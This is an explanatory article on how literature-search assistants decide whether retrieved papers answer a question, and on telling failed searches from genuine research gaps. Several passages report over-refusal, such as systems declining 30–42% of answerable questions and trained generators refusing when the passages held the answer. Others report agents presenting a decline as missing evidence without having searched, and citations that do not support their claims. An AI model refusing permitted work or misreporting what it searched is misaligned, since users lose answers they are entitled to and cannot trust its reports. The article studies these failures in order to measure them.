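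Retrieved abstracts made two newer models abstain more often, the opposite of the 2024 pattern. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe an assistant that their group in Leipzig runs over a collection of 68,500 papers. They asked two open-weight models from Alibaba 199 multiple-choice biology questions, first with no papers and then with the five nearest abstracts. With the abstracts, abstention rose from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8.

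This doesn't show that newer models judge their evidence better. Without context, multiple-choice questions encourage guessing while FreshQA's questions encourage refusal, so the two studies had opposite baselines. The extra refusals weren't very selective. Qwen3.8 gave 56 fewer wrong answers but 35 fewer right ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 40.3% to 42.0%.

### The cost of a hard rule

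The simplest policy is to decline whenever the rater finds the context insufficient, but this can lose more right answers than it prevents wrong ones. GPT-4o was tested on 500 questions from HotPotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts. About 220 had sufficient context and 280 did not. GPT-4o answered roughly 158 of the 220 correctly, and 167 of the 280. Declining all 280 would lose those 167 right answers and prevent at most 113 wrong ones. The policy does much better for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the human-labelled questions, where it would lose five right answers and prevent 21 wrong ones.

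Not all of the lost answers are worth keeping. Joren and colleagues found several reasons why models were right without sufficient context. Some questions had a yes-or-no answer or only two options, so a guess had a good chance of being right. In other cases the model had learned the answer in training, or the rater had made a mistake. The transplant question also has a yes-or-no answer, and a correct guess would be no use to a doctor.

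Answers from the generator's memory are a particular problem in a literature-based system because users expect answers to come from the papers. They are hard to notice when they are correct, as most of Gemini's were in the test by Do Rosario and colleagues. Answers that combine memory with the retrieved passages are even harder to notice. Joren and colleagues describe a question about the role an actress had played, for which the passages listed the actresses but not their roles, so the model had to supply the role from memory. In a scientific answer of this kind, the citation would support half of the claim, and a reader who checked it might accept the other half as well.

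A builder can look for such answers by asking the generator the same question without any passages. If it gives the same answer, that answer may have come from memory. If the answer changes, the passages had some influence, but they may still not support all of it, so the builder also has to check each claim against them.

Instead of a hard rule, Joren and colleagues combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. For models that were cheap to run, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge each one five times. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. A logistic regression then estimates the chance that the answer is wrong:

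P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·s + c·p)))

Here s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, p is the model's confidence, and a, b and c are weights fitted to earlier questions whose answers are known. The system declines when the estimate is too high. It can therefore still answer when the context is labelled "insufficient" if the model is confident enough, and decline when the label is "sufficient" but confidence is low. It needs to be able to decline even with sufficient context because between 3% and 25% of models' responses were wrong on the human-labelled pairs with sufficient context.

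On HotPotQA, combining the label with the model's confidence raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 5% when it answered about 70% of them. Gemma 2 27B gained more than 10% when it answered the fewest questions. On Musique, a harder set of questions that require several facts, Gemma got so few right that the label received no weight.

This combination still permits confident answers from memory. A literature-based system would do better to use the signals separately. It could use the sufficiency label to decide whether it may present an answer as coming from the papers, and confidence to decide whether to show an answer from memory, labelled as such and without citations.

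### Where the definition strains in science

By design, the definition counts a context as sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. A check that required the correct answer would be unusable, because nobody has that answer when a user asks a question. A small flawed trial or a retracted paper can therefore make a context sufficient. The label shows only that the papers provide an answer, so the system still has to examine the evidence behind it.

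Contradictions are harder to handle. Suppose the corpus did contain two trials of melatonin in transplant recipients, one that found a benefit and one that found none. If the passages showed that the trials used different doses, the system could give a separate answer for each dose. If nothing explained the difference, the context would be insufficient and a hard rule would make the system decline to answer. The user would then learn less than from an ordinary search, which would have shown both trials. The same would happen with every contested finding, where users most need a synthesis.

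One fix is to change the question that the rater judges. When trials conflict, "Does melatonin improve sleep after a kidney transplant?" has no definitive answer, but the system can answer "What have studies found about melatonin and sleep after a kidney transplant?" by reporting that two trials disagree. The rewording also lets the system use inconclusive studies, since "one trial, too small to tell" is a useful answer. A builder would need to test this approach on real disagreements, because the 93% result doesn't cover this use.

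Another solution is to replace the yes-or-no label with a graded rating. FootprintRAG, the interface that Liu and colleagues built for exploring papers, has a language model rate each passage's support as high, medium or low. It also keeps discarded passages so that a researcher can restore them.

MuninAI's long-report mode records every finding with its value, unit, supporting quotation and source. It groups these records by sub-question and compares the values, so it can report both values when they differ. This should work well for conflicting measurements, but it won't catch disagreements over interpretation when two papers report the same number.

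### Generating near questions and training a classifier

Builders need near questions to test any of these checks, and real ones are slow to collect. In Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, a language model generates them from a document:

1. The model lists the main claims in the document.
2. The software hides a third of the claims, and the model guesses what they were without seeing the document. It repeats this until every claim has had its turn, and then runs the whole cycle several times.
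3. The model discards any guess that the document supports.
4. It turns each remaining guess into a question, then removes questions that it judges the document can answer.

The guesses fit the subject because the model wrote them to match the surrounding claims. The procedure used 2,000 news articles to produce about 10,000 questions that their source articles don't answer and 9,000 that they do, at a cost of around $80. Human annotators agreed with 94.9% of the labels in a sample of 216. Five retrievers ranked the source article first for 46% to 56% of the unanswerable questions. Many of these questions would therefore pass a check on topic.

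Peng and colleagues measured how often models pointed out that the article didn't contain the answer. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 did so for 13.9% of the unanswerable questions and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for 71.0%. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's rate to 92.0%. The researchers credit the reasoning, but the prompt also told the model to say when the article didn't contain the answer, which could account for much of the gain. The test included no answerable questions, so a model that called every question unanswerable would have scored 100%.

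Most of the models did worst on science articles. Llama 3.3 70B identified 60.0% of the unanswerable science questions with the plain prompt, compared with 82.4% for sport. Peng and colleagues suggest that science writing leaves more premises unstated. Research papers probably leave out even more than science news does, so a builder shouldn't expect the average result to hold for a scientific corpus.

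The researchers also trained a classifier on a generator's internal state. They fed the generator the question and document, followed by a token it had never seen in training. Its final layer produced a list of numbers for this token that reflected everything before it. A small neural network learned to predict from those numbers whether the document answered the question. Classifiers built on three small models consistently beat the same models answering a direct prompt, and the one built on a 3-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

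The comparison wasn't quite fair to prompting. The direct prompt tested whether the question mentioned people, places or other entities missing from the document, rather than whether the document answered it. The generation procedure also used this prompt as its final filter, so its questions tend to mention something that isn't in the document. A classifier could score well by spotting unfamiliar names, but it would then miss the transplant question, whose terms all appear in the passages.

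For the sleep corpus, a builder could keep the procedure and replace the filter with the sufficiency rater. The builder would also have to check each question against the whole corpus, because one paper may answer a question that another leaves open.

### Training the generator to decline

A builder with access to the generator's parameters can instead train it to recognise insufficient passages. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, sort training questions by what the model knows and what the retrieved passages contain. A question counts as known if the model, without passages, answers it correctly in a large enough share of repeated attempts. GPT-4o judges whether the passages contain or imply the correct answer. Each of the four groups gets its own preferred and rejected responses:

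| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with the passages |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with or without the passages |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; the correct answer |

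Rejecting a correct answer in the last group may seem odd, but it stops the training from rewarding lucky guesses. The main method is direct preference optimisation, whose loss for each pair of responses is

L = −log σ(τ [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)])

where p is the probability that the model gives a response, τ sets how strongly differences count, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. A further term trains the model directly on the preferred responses, and another trains it to predict which group a question belongs to.

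Sun and colleagues applied this training to Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that other researchers had already tuned to handle irrelevant passages. Beforehand, the 7-billion-parameter version never declined, even when its instructions encouraged it to. Afterwards it declined 65.0% of the questions in the last group. But only 61.7% of its refusals were for questions in that group, so more than a third were false refusals. Its success rate on questions it could answer only with the help of the passages also fell, from 61.7% to 52.8%, though the two larger models showed no such loss.

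The researchers also tried sorting questions only by whether the passages contained the answer, which in effect trains the hard rule into the model. The model then declined to answer 77.3% of the questions in the last group, but its overall score was 58.9% instead of 64.1%. This score counts both correct answers and justified refusals.

That comparison treats a correct answer from memory as a success. In a literature-based system, training on the second row of the table would teach the generator to answer even when the papers contain nothing it can cite. A builder could change the preferred response in that row to one that says the papers don't contain the answer and labels anything further as from memory. The published results can't be assumed to hold for that version, or for scientific papers, since all three test sets were general-knowledge questions.

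Joren and colleagues had less success with a simpler method. They trained Mistral 3 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages, replacing the answers to 400 with "I don't know". Even when the passages for all 400 were insufficient, the tuned model declined 2.0% of HotPotQA questions, down from 9.2% before tuning, and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. Training on correct answers alone reduced abstention to zero, so the "I don't know" examples helped a little.

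The training data may explain the failure. Only 44% of the HotPotQA questions in the pool had sufficient context, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 did not. Replacing 400 answers trained the model to decline on those examples, but around 720 others still trained it to answer from insufficient passages. It would be better to label every insufficient example consistently, or to leave out the ones that keep their original answers.

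Training also makes the system specific to one generator. The groups depend on what a particular model can already answer, so a builder who switches models has to sort the questions again and retrain. Ratings and classifiers also need retesting after a switch, but the builder can keep a rater that uses only the question and passages.

### Requiring a quotation

In MuninAI, a reading agent (a language-model process with its own instructions) opens the full text of promising papers. The agent must quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none. Software can check that the quoted sentence occurs in the paper. If the first papers don't help, the system can search again, though the builder must decide when it should stop. MuninAI uses neither a separate rater nor special training.

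Fischer and colleagues tested this with 50 questions, each of which depended on a single paper in the corpus. They asked the system each question twice, once with the paper present and once after removing it from every index. They cut off internet access for both runs so that the system couldn't find the missing papers online. They also added OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to the two Qwen models.

| Result | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | gpt-oss-20b |
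|---|---|---|---|
| Declined with the paper present | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Declined with the paper removed | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Questions answered correctly with the paper present | 32 | 27 | 20 |
| Of these, declined after removal | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| Of these, still correct after removal | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Of these, wrong after removal | 3 | 1 | 0 |

(Two of gpt-oss-20b's 20 answers fitted none of the categories.)

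Removing the evidence for a question while leaving the rest of the corpus unchanged is a good test for builders to copy, because it creates near questions for which the correct response is known. The system usually detected that the evidence was missing. The answers that stayed correct probably came from the model's memory or from related papers.

In the run shown in the top row of the table, every question had its source paper in the corpus, yet the system declined to answer between 30% and 42% of them. A builder who looked only at the runs with missing papers would overlook these false refusals. The system is also slow. With internet access off, Qwen3.8 took 96 seconds per question inside MuninAI and eight seconds on its own.

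The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the quotation rule. An earlier version of MuninAI correctly abstained only 20.0% of the time when papers were missing from the corpus, and this rose to 66.7% after an upgrade that added explicit detection of missing papers. The rule also applies only to the reading agent. When that agent finds nothing, the main model still decides whether to answer, so it can answer from memory.

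The agent can misinterpret a sentence even when it quotes it accurately. Fischer and colleagues found this error in about 9% of its positive answers. For example, the agent could answer the transplant question with a sentence about dialysis patients, and a check for exact wording would pass it. Running the sufficiency rater on the quoted sentence and its surrounding paragraph might catch some of these errors. The agent can also open the wrong paper if the main model gives it the wrong identifier, and every quotation will then be accurate but irrelevant.

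### Finding these failures in the logs

If a log records only "answered" or "declined", its readers can't tell missing evidence from broken software. MuninAI's reading agent uses five outcome codes. One means that the agent read the paper and the answer wasn't there, and only this code is evidence about what a paper contains. The other four mean that the agent couldn't extract the text, several papers matched the reference, the paper was outside the part of the corpus the user had selected, or the system couldn't obtain the paper.

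For each question, the log should also hold the passages, the rater's explanation, the model's confidence, any quotations and the final answer. The failures of the different methods then leave recognisable traces:

| Sign in the log | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The rater accepts passages about different groups of people | It supplied a missing link | Read its list of smaller questions |
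| The rater rejects passages that each give a clear but different answer | The finding is contested | Rate the question "What have studies found?" |
| An answer follows an "insufficient" label | The generator used memory or guessed | Ask again without passages |
| A classifier flags new names but passes questions made of familiar terms | It learned to spot missing names | Test questions whose terms all occur in the passages |
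| A trained generator gives its stock refusal although the passages contain the answer | Training made it too cautious | Compare it with the untrained version |
| A quotation is exact but concerns other people or another paper | The agent misread it or opened the wrong paper | Compare the population and title with the question |
| Refusals rise after a change to how the system prepares passages | The change removed needed facts | Supply the full text |
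| The response is empty | The model and software are incompatible | Count it separately from refusals |

The last two happened during MuninAI's development. An early version summarised passages before answering, which removed the numbers needed to answer many questions, so the model declined. When the team replaced this with full-text reading, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 86.4%. In the test with five abstracts, gpt-oss-20b ended 162 of its 199 turns without a final message, and these could have been miscounted as cautious refusals.

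Logs can also be incomplete. Fischer and colleagues at first found that MuninAI's answers were no better supported by their sources than answers based on five abstracts, and three runs on two models gave the same result. But the log had left out the passages from two stages of the search. Once these were restored, 54% to 63% of claims were supported for the Qwen models in MuninAI, compared with 28% to 29% with the five abstracts.

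## Telling a failed search from a gap in the research

Suppose the sufficiency rater finds that none of the retrieved passages answers the question about melatonin after a kidney transplant. The search may have missed a trial in the corpus, a trial may exist outside the corpus, or nobody may have run one, which would make the question a research gap. The system would retrieve the same passages in all three cases, so it can't use them to determine which one applies. If it reports that no studies exist, it makes the closed-world assumption and will sometimes be wrong.

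Human reviewers have the same problem. *Assessment of Duplicate Evidence in Systematic Reviews of Imaging Findings* examined 25 systematic reviews (reviews that follow a fixed search procedure) of scans of children with COVID-19. A new search found 28 eligible studies, 11 of which were in none of the reviews. The most recent of the largest reviews included only nine of the 28. Of the 19 it lacked, 15 came out after its search, and it probably missed the other four.

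### When studies find no effect

A successful search can also return trials in which melatonin made no significant difference. These trials are evidence about the question, though it may be weak, so the system shouldn't report that evidence is missing. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, explain that a non-significant result usually shows only that a trial failed to detect a difference, not that none exists.

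One trial compared the drug octreotide with injections for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With that few, the trial had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if the treatments differed by enough to matter to doctors. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

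Many small trials can mislead in the same way. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, yet all 24 combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths. A generator that summarised the 24 abstracts one by one would probably write that most trials found no benefit. It needs to report the effect size and confidence interval, or rely on an analysis that has already combined the trials.

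Sometimes "it doesn't work" is the right conclusion. Burton, writing on the Evidently Cochrane blog, accepts it when large numbers of patients show no detectable difference and any remaining effect must be trivially small. Many published null results do not meet that standard. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* reassessed 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On average they strongly supported the absence of an effect, but the strength of the evidence varied greatly and was generally higher in larger trials.

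Before writing that a treatment doesn't work, a system can check that the confidence interval excludes every benefit that would matter to a patient. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) criticises a trial that called removal of the adenoids "not effective" against ear infections, although its interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk. The trial was designed to detect a 25% reduction and may have ruled that out, but some patients would want a treatment that achieved 18%.

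### What an empty result is worth

When the search finds no relevant studies at all, the system can work out how likely each explanation is. Suppose that, before the search, there is a 70% chance that one study answers the question. If the study exists, there is an 80% chance that the corpus includes it, and if the corpus includes it, an 85% chance that the search finds it. The search can then come back empty in three ways:

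- No study exists: 1 − 0.7 = 0.300
- A study exists but isn't in the corpus: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.140
- A study is in the corpus but the search misses it: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.084

These add up to 0.524. Dividing each by the total gives a 57% chance that no study exists, up from 30% before the search, a 27% chance that one exists but is not in the corpus, and a 16% chance that the search missed one in the corpus. A system that always responded "no studies exist" in this situation would therefore be wrong 43% of the time.

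In general, if a study exists with probability e, is in the corpus with probability c and is found there with probability r, then

P(no study | empty result) = (1 − e) / (1 − e·c·r)

The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row. A "second search" here has the same 85% chance of success as the first and fails independently of it.

| Situation | No study exists | Not in the corpus | Missed |
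|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| A study was 95% likely beforehand | 14% | 54% | 32% |
| A study was 30% likely beforehand | 88% | 8% | 5% |
| Second search of the same corpus | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Corpus includes 95% of studies | 69% | 8% | 23% |
| 95% of studies and a second search | 86% | 10% | 4% |

After a second search, the builder gains more by adding papers or querying an outside database than by searching the same corpus again. Even a perfect search of that corpus would leave a 32% chance that the study exists elsewhere.

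The prior probability that a study exists matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. For a common question about a common drug, an empty result is more likely to mean that the search failed than that nobody has studied the question.

The example also assumes that at most one study exists. If there were instead either no studies or three, and the search had an independent 32% chance of missing each of the three, it would miss them all only 3% of the time. An empty result would then mean a 93% chance that no study exists. In practice the misses aren't independent, because a retriever that fails on one paper's terminology will tend to fail on other papers that use it. The true figure would lie between 57% and 93%.

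### Measuring what the search misses

A builder can estimate r with a known-item test. The builder picks papers known to be in the corpus, writes a question that each one answers, and counts how often the search finds the right paper. To estimate c, the builder can collect relevant papers from an outside source, such as the reference lists of recent reviews, and check how many are in the corpus.

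A search that finds every known paper in a test may still miss others. *Missing data as data* gives the "rule of three", which says that if something never happens in n cases, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. A search that finds all of 20 known papers could therefore still miss up to 15% of such papers. With 60 papers, the limit falls to 5%.

People who write a test question with the paper open tend to borrow its vocabulary, which makes the paper easier to find. Wording can decide whether a search succeeds, as it did for the medical assistant in Zanzibar, so each question should be worded in at least two ways. Papers that come easily to mind also tend to be famous, so a test set should include obscure ones.

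Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, tested how well GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could find known papers using web search. They typed 100 queries into the chatbots' public websites. Each query asked for papers on a given topic that had appeared on the preprint server arXiv in a given month. An earlier benchmark supplied lists of relevant papers that experts had checked.

| Model | Share of listed papers found | Share of returned papers on the list |
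|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.0% | 28.0% |

Some of the unlisted papers may have been relevant, but the low share of listed papers found makes an empty result weak evidence of a gap. If there is a 30% chance that no study exists, and a search has a 38% chance of finding the one study that might, then finding nothing raises the chance of a gap to only 41%.

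In one failed search, the researchers asked GPT-5 for papers from August 2023 on watermarking the output of language models without reducing its quality. It replied that it had found none matching the keywords. When they gave it the title of a paper on the list, it agreed that the paper fitted well. GPT-5 could recognise the paper as relevant, so the fault lay in the search. Wu and colleagues found that the chatbots tended to judge relevance from search snippets and mostly retrieved papers whose titles or abstracts closely matched the topic's wording.

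Asking for too much at once can also produce a false "not found". When the team asked GPT-5 for the bibliographic details of ten papers by exact title, it gave incomplete results in 66% of cases. An ordinary search engine returned each paper as its first result, and GPT-5 succeeded when asked for the papers individually. A system should therefore search for each item separately before concluding that it is missing. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may search better, which a builder can check by repeating the test.

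### A second search and what the overlap reveals

A second search is most useful when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Running the same embedding model on a slightly reworded question adds little. A keyword search, a different embedding model or another database is more likely to find what the first search missed. Different methods can still miss the same material, as the three search methods did in the earlier test on COVID-19 documents.

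If both searches find relevant papers, their overlap gives an estimate of how many both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose the first search finds 40 relevant papers on melatonin, the second finds 30, and 24 papers appear in both. The first search found 24 of the second's 30 papers, or 80%. If it found the same share of all relevant papers, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. In symbols,

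N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each search finds and m is the number in common. The two searches found 46 different papers between them, so they probably missed about four.

The estimate is too low if the searches tend to find the same papers. With an overlap of 29 instead of 24, the formula gives about 41, so the searches seem to have found everything. The estimate also leaves out papers outside the corpus, because neither search could find them.

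Capture-recapture can't assess an empty result directly. When neither search finds anything, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which has no value. Chapman's correction, a common adjustment for small samples, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

When all three counts are zero, the correction gives an estimate of 0, so software that uses it would estimate that no studies exist whenever both searches find nothing. A builder should block the calculation in that case and use the method on related questions instead. If the overlap suggests that the searches find most papers on melatonin in kidney patients, an empty result for transplant recipients is more convincing evidence of a gap in the research.

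### What a tool should state about its coverage

Users of public literature-search services such as Elicit, Consensus or Ai2's Asta can't inspect the index. To interpret an empty result, they need the developer to state which sources the index covers, when it last added papers from each and how many papers it holds in full. The total number of papers is much less useful. An index of 100 million papers may include few of the nursing journals in which a trial of sleep after transplantation would appear. If it holds just the abstract of a trial, a search will miss any sleep result that appears only in a table.

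The cut-off date needs to be the date the index was last updated, not the date the generator's training data ended. A system with a recent generator and an old index will miss recent trials in its search and may write about them from its training data. An out-of-date search can account for most of the missing studies, as in the review of children's scans, where 15 of the 19 had appeared after the search.

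A user can check these statements with a small known-item test, searching the service for twenty papers they already know on their own subject, including a few from the past three months. The results will show whether the service has large holes in its coverage. This test also compares services more fairly than their advertised totals do, because a service may cover one field well and another poorly.

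### How Cochrane reports an empty search

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, has long reported searches that found no suitable studies, in what it calls "empty reviews". Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues (2012), in *Empty Reviews*, counted 376 among the 4,320 reviews in its database in August 2010, or 8.7%. Cochrane (2022) found 495 among 6,488 new and updated records from the following 11 years, or 7.6%. It suggests the share may have fallen because more reviews now accept studies other than randomised trials.

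These rates roughly indicate how often a question that experts consider worth reviewing has no suitable study. If a system's users asked similar questions, about 91% of them would have a suitable study. With the corpus and search from the example above, there would then be only a 23% chance that an empty result reflected a gap in the research. But experts may avoid questions they expect to have no studies, so gaps could well be more common among other users' questions.

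A review is empty when "no studies are found that meet the inclusion criteria", according to *Reporting empty reviews and results from excluded studies* (2017), guidance from Cochrane's group on the organisation of care. Those criteria can be strict, so an empty review doesn't mean that nobody has studied the subject. For example, the *Empty reviews policy* of Cochrane Lung Cancer allows an empty review when the search finds no randomised trials. The policy expects the review to make clear that high-quality evidence is lacking, but observational studies may still exist.

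The reviews that Yaffe and colleagues counted listed an average of 9.6 excluded studies each, although a few very long lists raised the average and a quarter of the reviews listed none. The researchers suggest that a review can be empty because the field is new, the question is very specific or the criteria are too demanding. A literature-based system could find out which reason applies by relaxing one condition at a time. For the transplant question, it could first look for any study of melatonin in transplant recipients, then for trials in other kidney patients. If the first search finds one, the gap concerns the type of study.

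Reviewers disagree about what to do with the excluded studies. Yaffe and colleagues describe an exchange in which Lang and co-authors wanted empty reviews to note what ineligible studies had observed, while Green and co-authors warned that conclusions based on such studies could mislead readers. A sensible compromise for a literature-based system is to list the nearest studies, explain why each falls short, and draw no conclusion from them about the original question.

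Empty reviews also go out of date. Yaffe and colleagues found that 56 of the 376 had gone more than five years without an update. Any statement that research is missing therefore needs the date of the search. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a review with a search date in September 2026, divides its negative statements into three grades. "Not identified by our search" is the only one that a search can support on its own. "Not reported in an identified study" is a claim about a particular publication, which a reader can check. "Testable but not yet tested" means that a measurement is possible in principle but nobody has made it. When a search finds nothing, the system should normally use the first grade and state which sources it searched and when.

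### Finding papers that describe the gap

Sometimes a paper in the corpus states that no trial has tested a treatment. A system that has found no trial can search for such statements, which are better evidence of a gap than its own failure to find a trial. It needs to try several wordings. *Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing* identified 15 empty reviews in nursing, few of which used the word "empty" in the title. They used phrases such as "no eligible studies" and "no results" instead.

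*GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can extract research gaps from papers. It distinguishes explicit gaps, which a paper states, from implicit ones, which a reader has to infer. For example, if a drug improves a biomarker in mice but the biomarker is a poor guide to health in humans, a reader can infer that it is unknown whether the drug helps patients.

For explicit gaps, the researchers tested models on 286 paragraphs from biodiversity assessments, which contained 657 labelled gap statements. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of labelled gaps found with the share of extracted gaps that were correct. A set of COVID-19 papers was harder, partly because authors often implied gaps through surprising numbers. GPT-5 found 63.5% of the 973 labelled statements in that set, and all seven models together found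 80.4%.

For implicit gaps, the team took 212 biomedical paragraphs, removed the concluding statement about what research was needed, and asked the models to infer it. GPT-5 succeeded on 84.4% of the paragraphs after seeing three worked examples. This score is lenient because a paragraph counted as a success if any of the model's proposed gaps matched the removed one, even if the others were false.

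The system can't assume that a gap extracted from a paper is still open. In a further test, GPT-4o listed gaps from about two dozen full papers, and 18 of the papers' corresponding authors reviewed them. They judged 83.3% of the gaps factually true, but fully agreed that the question was still open in only 56% of cases and partly agreed in another 25.9%. When a paper from 2019 says that no trial exists, the system should search for trials published since then.

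### When to stop searching

A system that keeps rewording its query needs a rule for when to stop. In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, Dong, Lin and Ding (2026) propose that the system stop and answer once it has enough evidence. After each round, a language model labels every new document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant and adds it to a running record. If the record is not enough to answer the question, the model lists what is missing or in conflict, notes which directions were unproductive and writes a new query.

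When the model reaches the maximum number of rounds, it decides whether to abstain. It should abstain if important parts of the question still lack support, new documents are mostly unhelpful and the same dead ends keep recurring. These conditions describe an exhausted search well, but Dong and colleagues report no test of the abstention rule. They measured only whether answers matched the reference answers on five general-knowledge question sets.

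Later rounds added little in those tests. Raising the limit from five rounds to six left scores almost unchanged on 2,000 questions from each set. The searches ran over Wikipedia, so a builder with a scientific corpus should find the limit by testing. Keeping irrelevant documents in the record helped, since discarding them lowered F1 from 0.642 to 0.611 on one set of questions that need several facts.

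More searching can also make a system less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested nine models on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because the answer was unknown, the question had a false premise, or the question left out necessary details. Search raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but reduced how often they abstained on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

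Most of this fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. On questions with unknown answers, which are the closest to research gaps, search barely changed the average for those eight models (63.1% without it and 63.5% with it).

There is better evidence for concern about letting the model search many times. When the researchers raised the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, but it abstained less and less often on unanswerable ones. GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, so a fresh session may be safer for a question that looks like a gap in the research.

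The retrieved documents help explain why models don't abstain. Six models abstained on 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved, since people write more about what they know than about what they don't. This comparison doesn't prove that such documents cause abstention, because questions widely known to be unanswered may be easier to recognise as unanswerable anyway. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind per question to the corpus raised abstention by only 3.6 percentage points.

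Changing the instructions worked better. Telling the models they could abstain raised the average rate from 50.2% to 60.2%, and adding examples raised it to 63.4%. Each change lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. A builder could combine these instructions with a limit on rounds and a separate search for papers that describe the gap.

### What agents do with unsolved questions

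*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collected 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions from papers, trial registries and expert bodies. It was difficult to tell whether they were still open. A language model that judged each question only from its source's description never labelled one "answered" or "unknown". When the model had to look for later evidence, it changed the status of 56.5% of 200 sampled questions.

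Jeong then checked the 657 hardest questions again and found no sign that anyone had answered them. If the check found every existing answer, the rule of three would put the share of answered questions below 0.5%. But nobody has measured how many answers the check misses, and Jeong acknowledges that it can't detect a question settled in a guideline or narrative review. It did find all 34 planted test items, but that result is compatible with missing 9% of similar items. As with any claim based on an empty search, some of the questions listed as open may already have been answered.

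To see how agents handle such questions, Jeong gave language models ten biomedical search tools and graded each response against a question-specific checklist. Responses earned points for relevant facts, real evidence and admitting what is unknown, and were penalised for falsely claiming that the tools returned nothing. A question counted as solved if the response scored at least half the available points. On the 423 questions that three open-weight models had all failed, GPT-5.5 solved 59.6% with tools and 55.6% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

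Some agents often didn't search at all. On a set of 525 questions from research-priority documents, GLM-5.1 made no tool calls on 65% and DeepSeek-V4 on 62%, compared with 22% for Qwen3.6. If an agent declines without searching, its response looks like a report of missing evidence but contains no information about the literature. The log should record the number of searches, and the system should never write "not identified by our search" when that number is zero.

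Only about 35 of the agents' 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, pointed to records that didn't exist. But a language-model judge found that 15.9% of 4,649 genuine citations didn't support the claim beside them. In one case, a model gave roughly the right figure for a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. A second judge from a different company put the rate at 10.6%. Non-experts who checked a sample also flagged fewer citations than the first judge, so the exact rate is uncertain.

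A wrong citation can hide a research gap, because the user sees a real paper instead of a statement that the search found no supporting paper. If neither the cited passage nor any other paper supports a claim, the system should treat that part of the question as having no results.

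## Checking what the question takes for granted

A system can find relevant papers, judge them sufficient and still mislead the user, because the question may assume something false. A user who asks "Why does phone light at bedtime cause insomnia?" is asking only for a mechanism, and a corpus on sleep probably contains several papers that propose one. An answer built from them would imply that phone light causes insomnia, even if none of those papers reported a test of that claim.

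### What a question presupposes

Philosophers first studied this problem in statements. P. F. Strawson argued in "On Referring" (1950) that someone who says the king of France is wise, when France has no king, has said nothing true or false, because the question of the king's wisdom doesn't arise.

The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel extended the idea to questions in *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976). They define a question as presupposing a statement if the question can have a true direct answer only when that statement is true. "Why does phone light at bedtime cause insomnia?" presupposes that phone light does cause insomnia, because if it doesn't, every answer of the form "Phone light at bedtime causes insomnia because..." is false. "Does phone light at bedtime cause insomnia?" doesn't presuppose this, since "no" is a direct answer.

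The wording of a question often reveals what it presupposes. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) lists common words and constructions that signal a presupposition, including question words, "the", possessives and verbs such as "discover". "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" presupposes that she discovered it. The question in the paper's title presupposes that some linguist invented the lightbulb, and in January 2021 Google answered "Thomas Edison".

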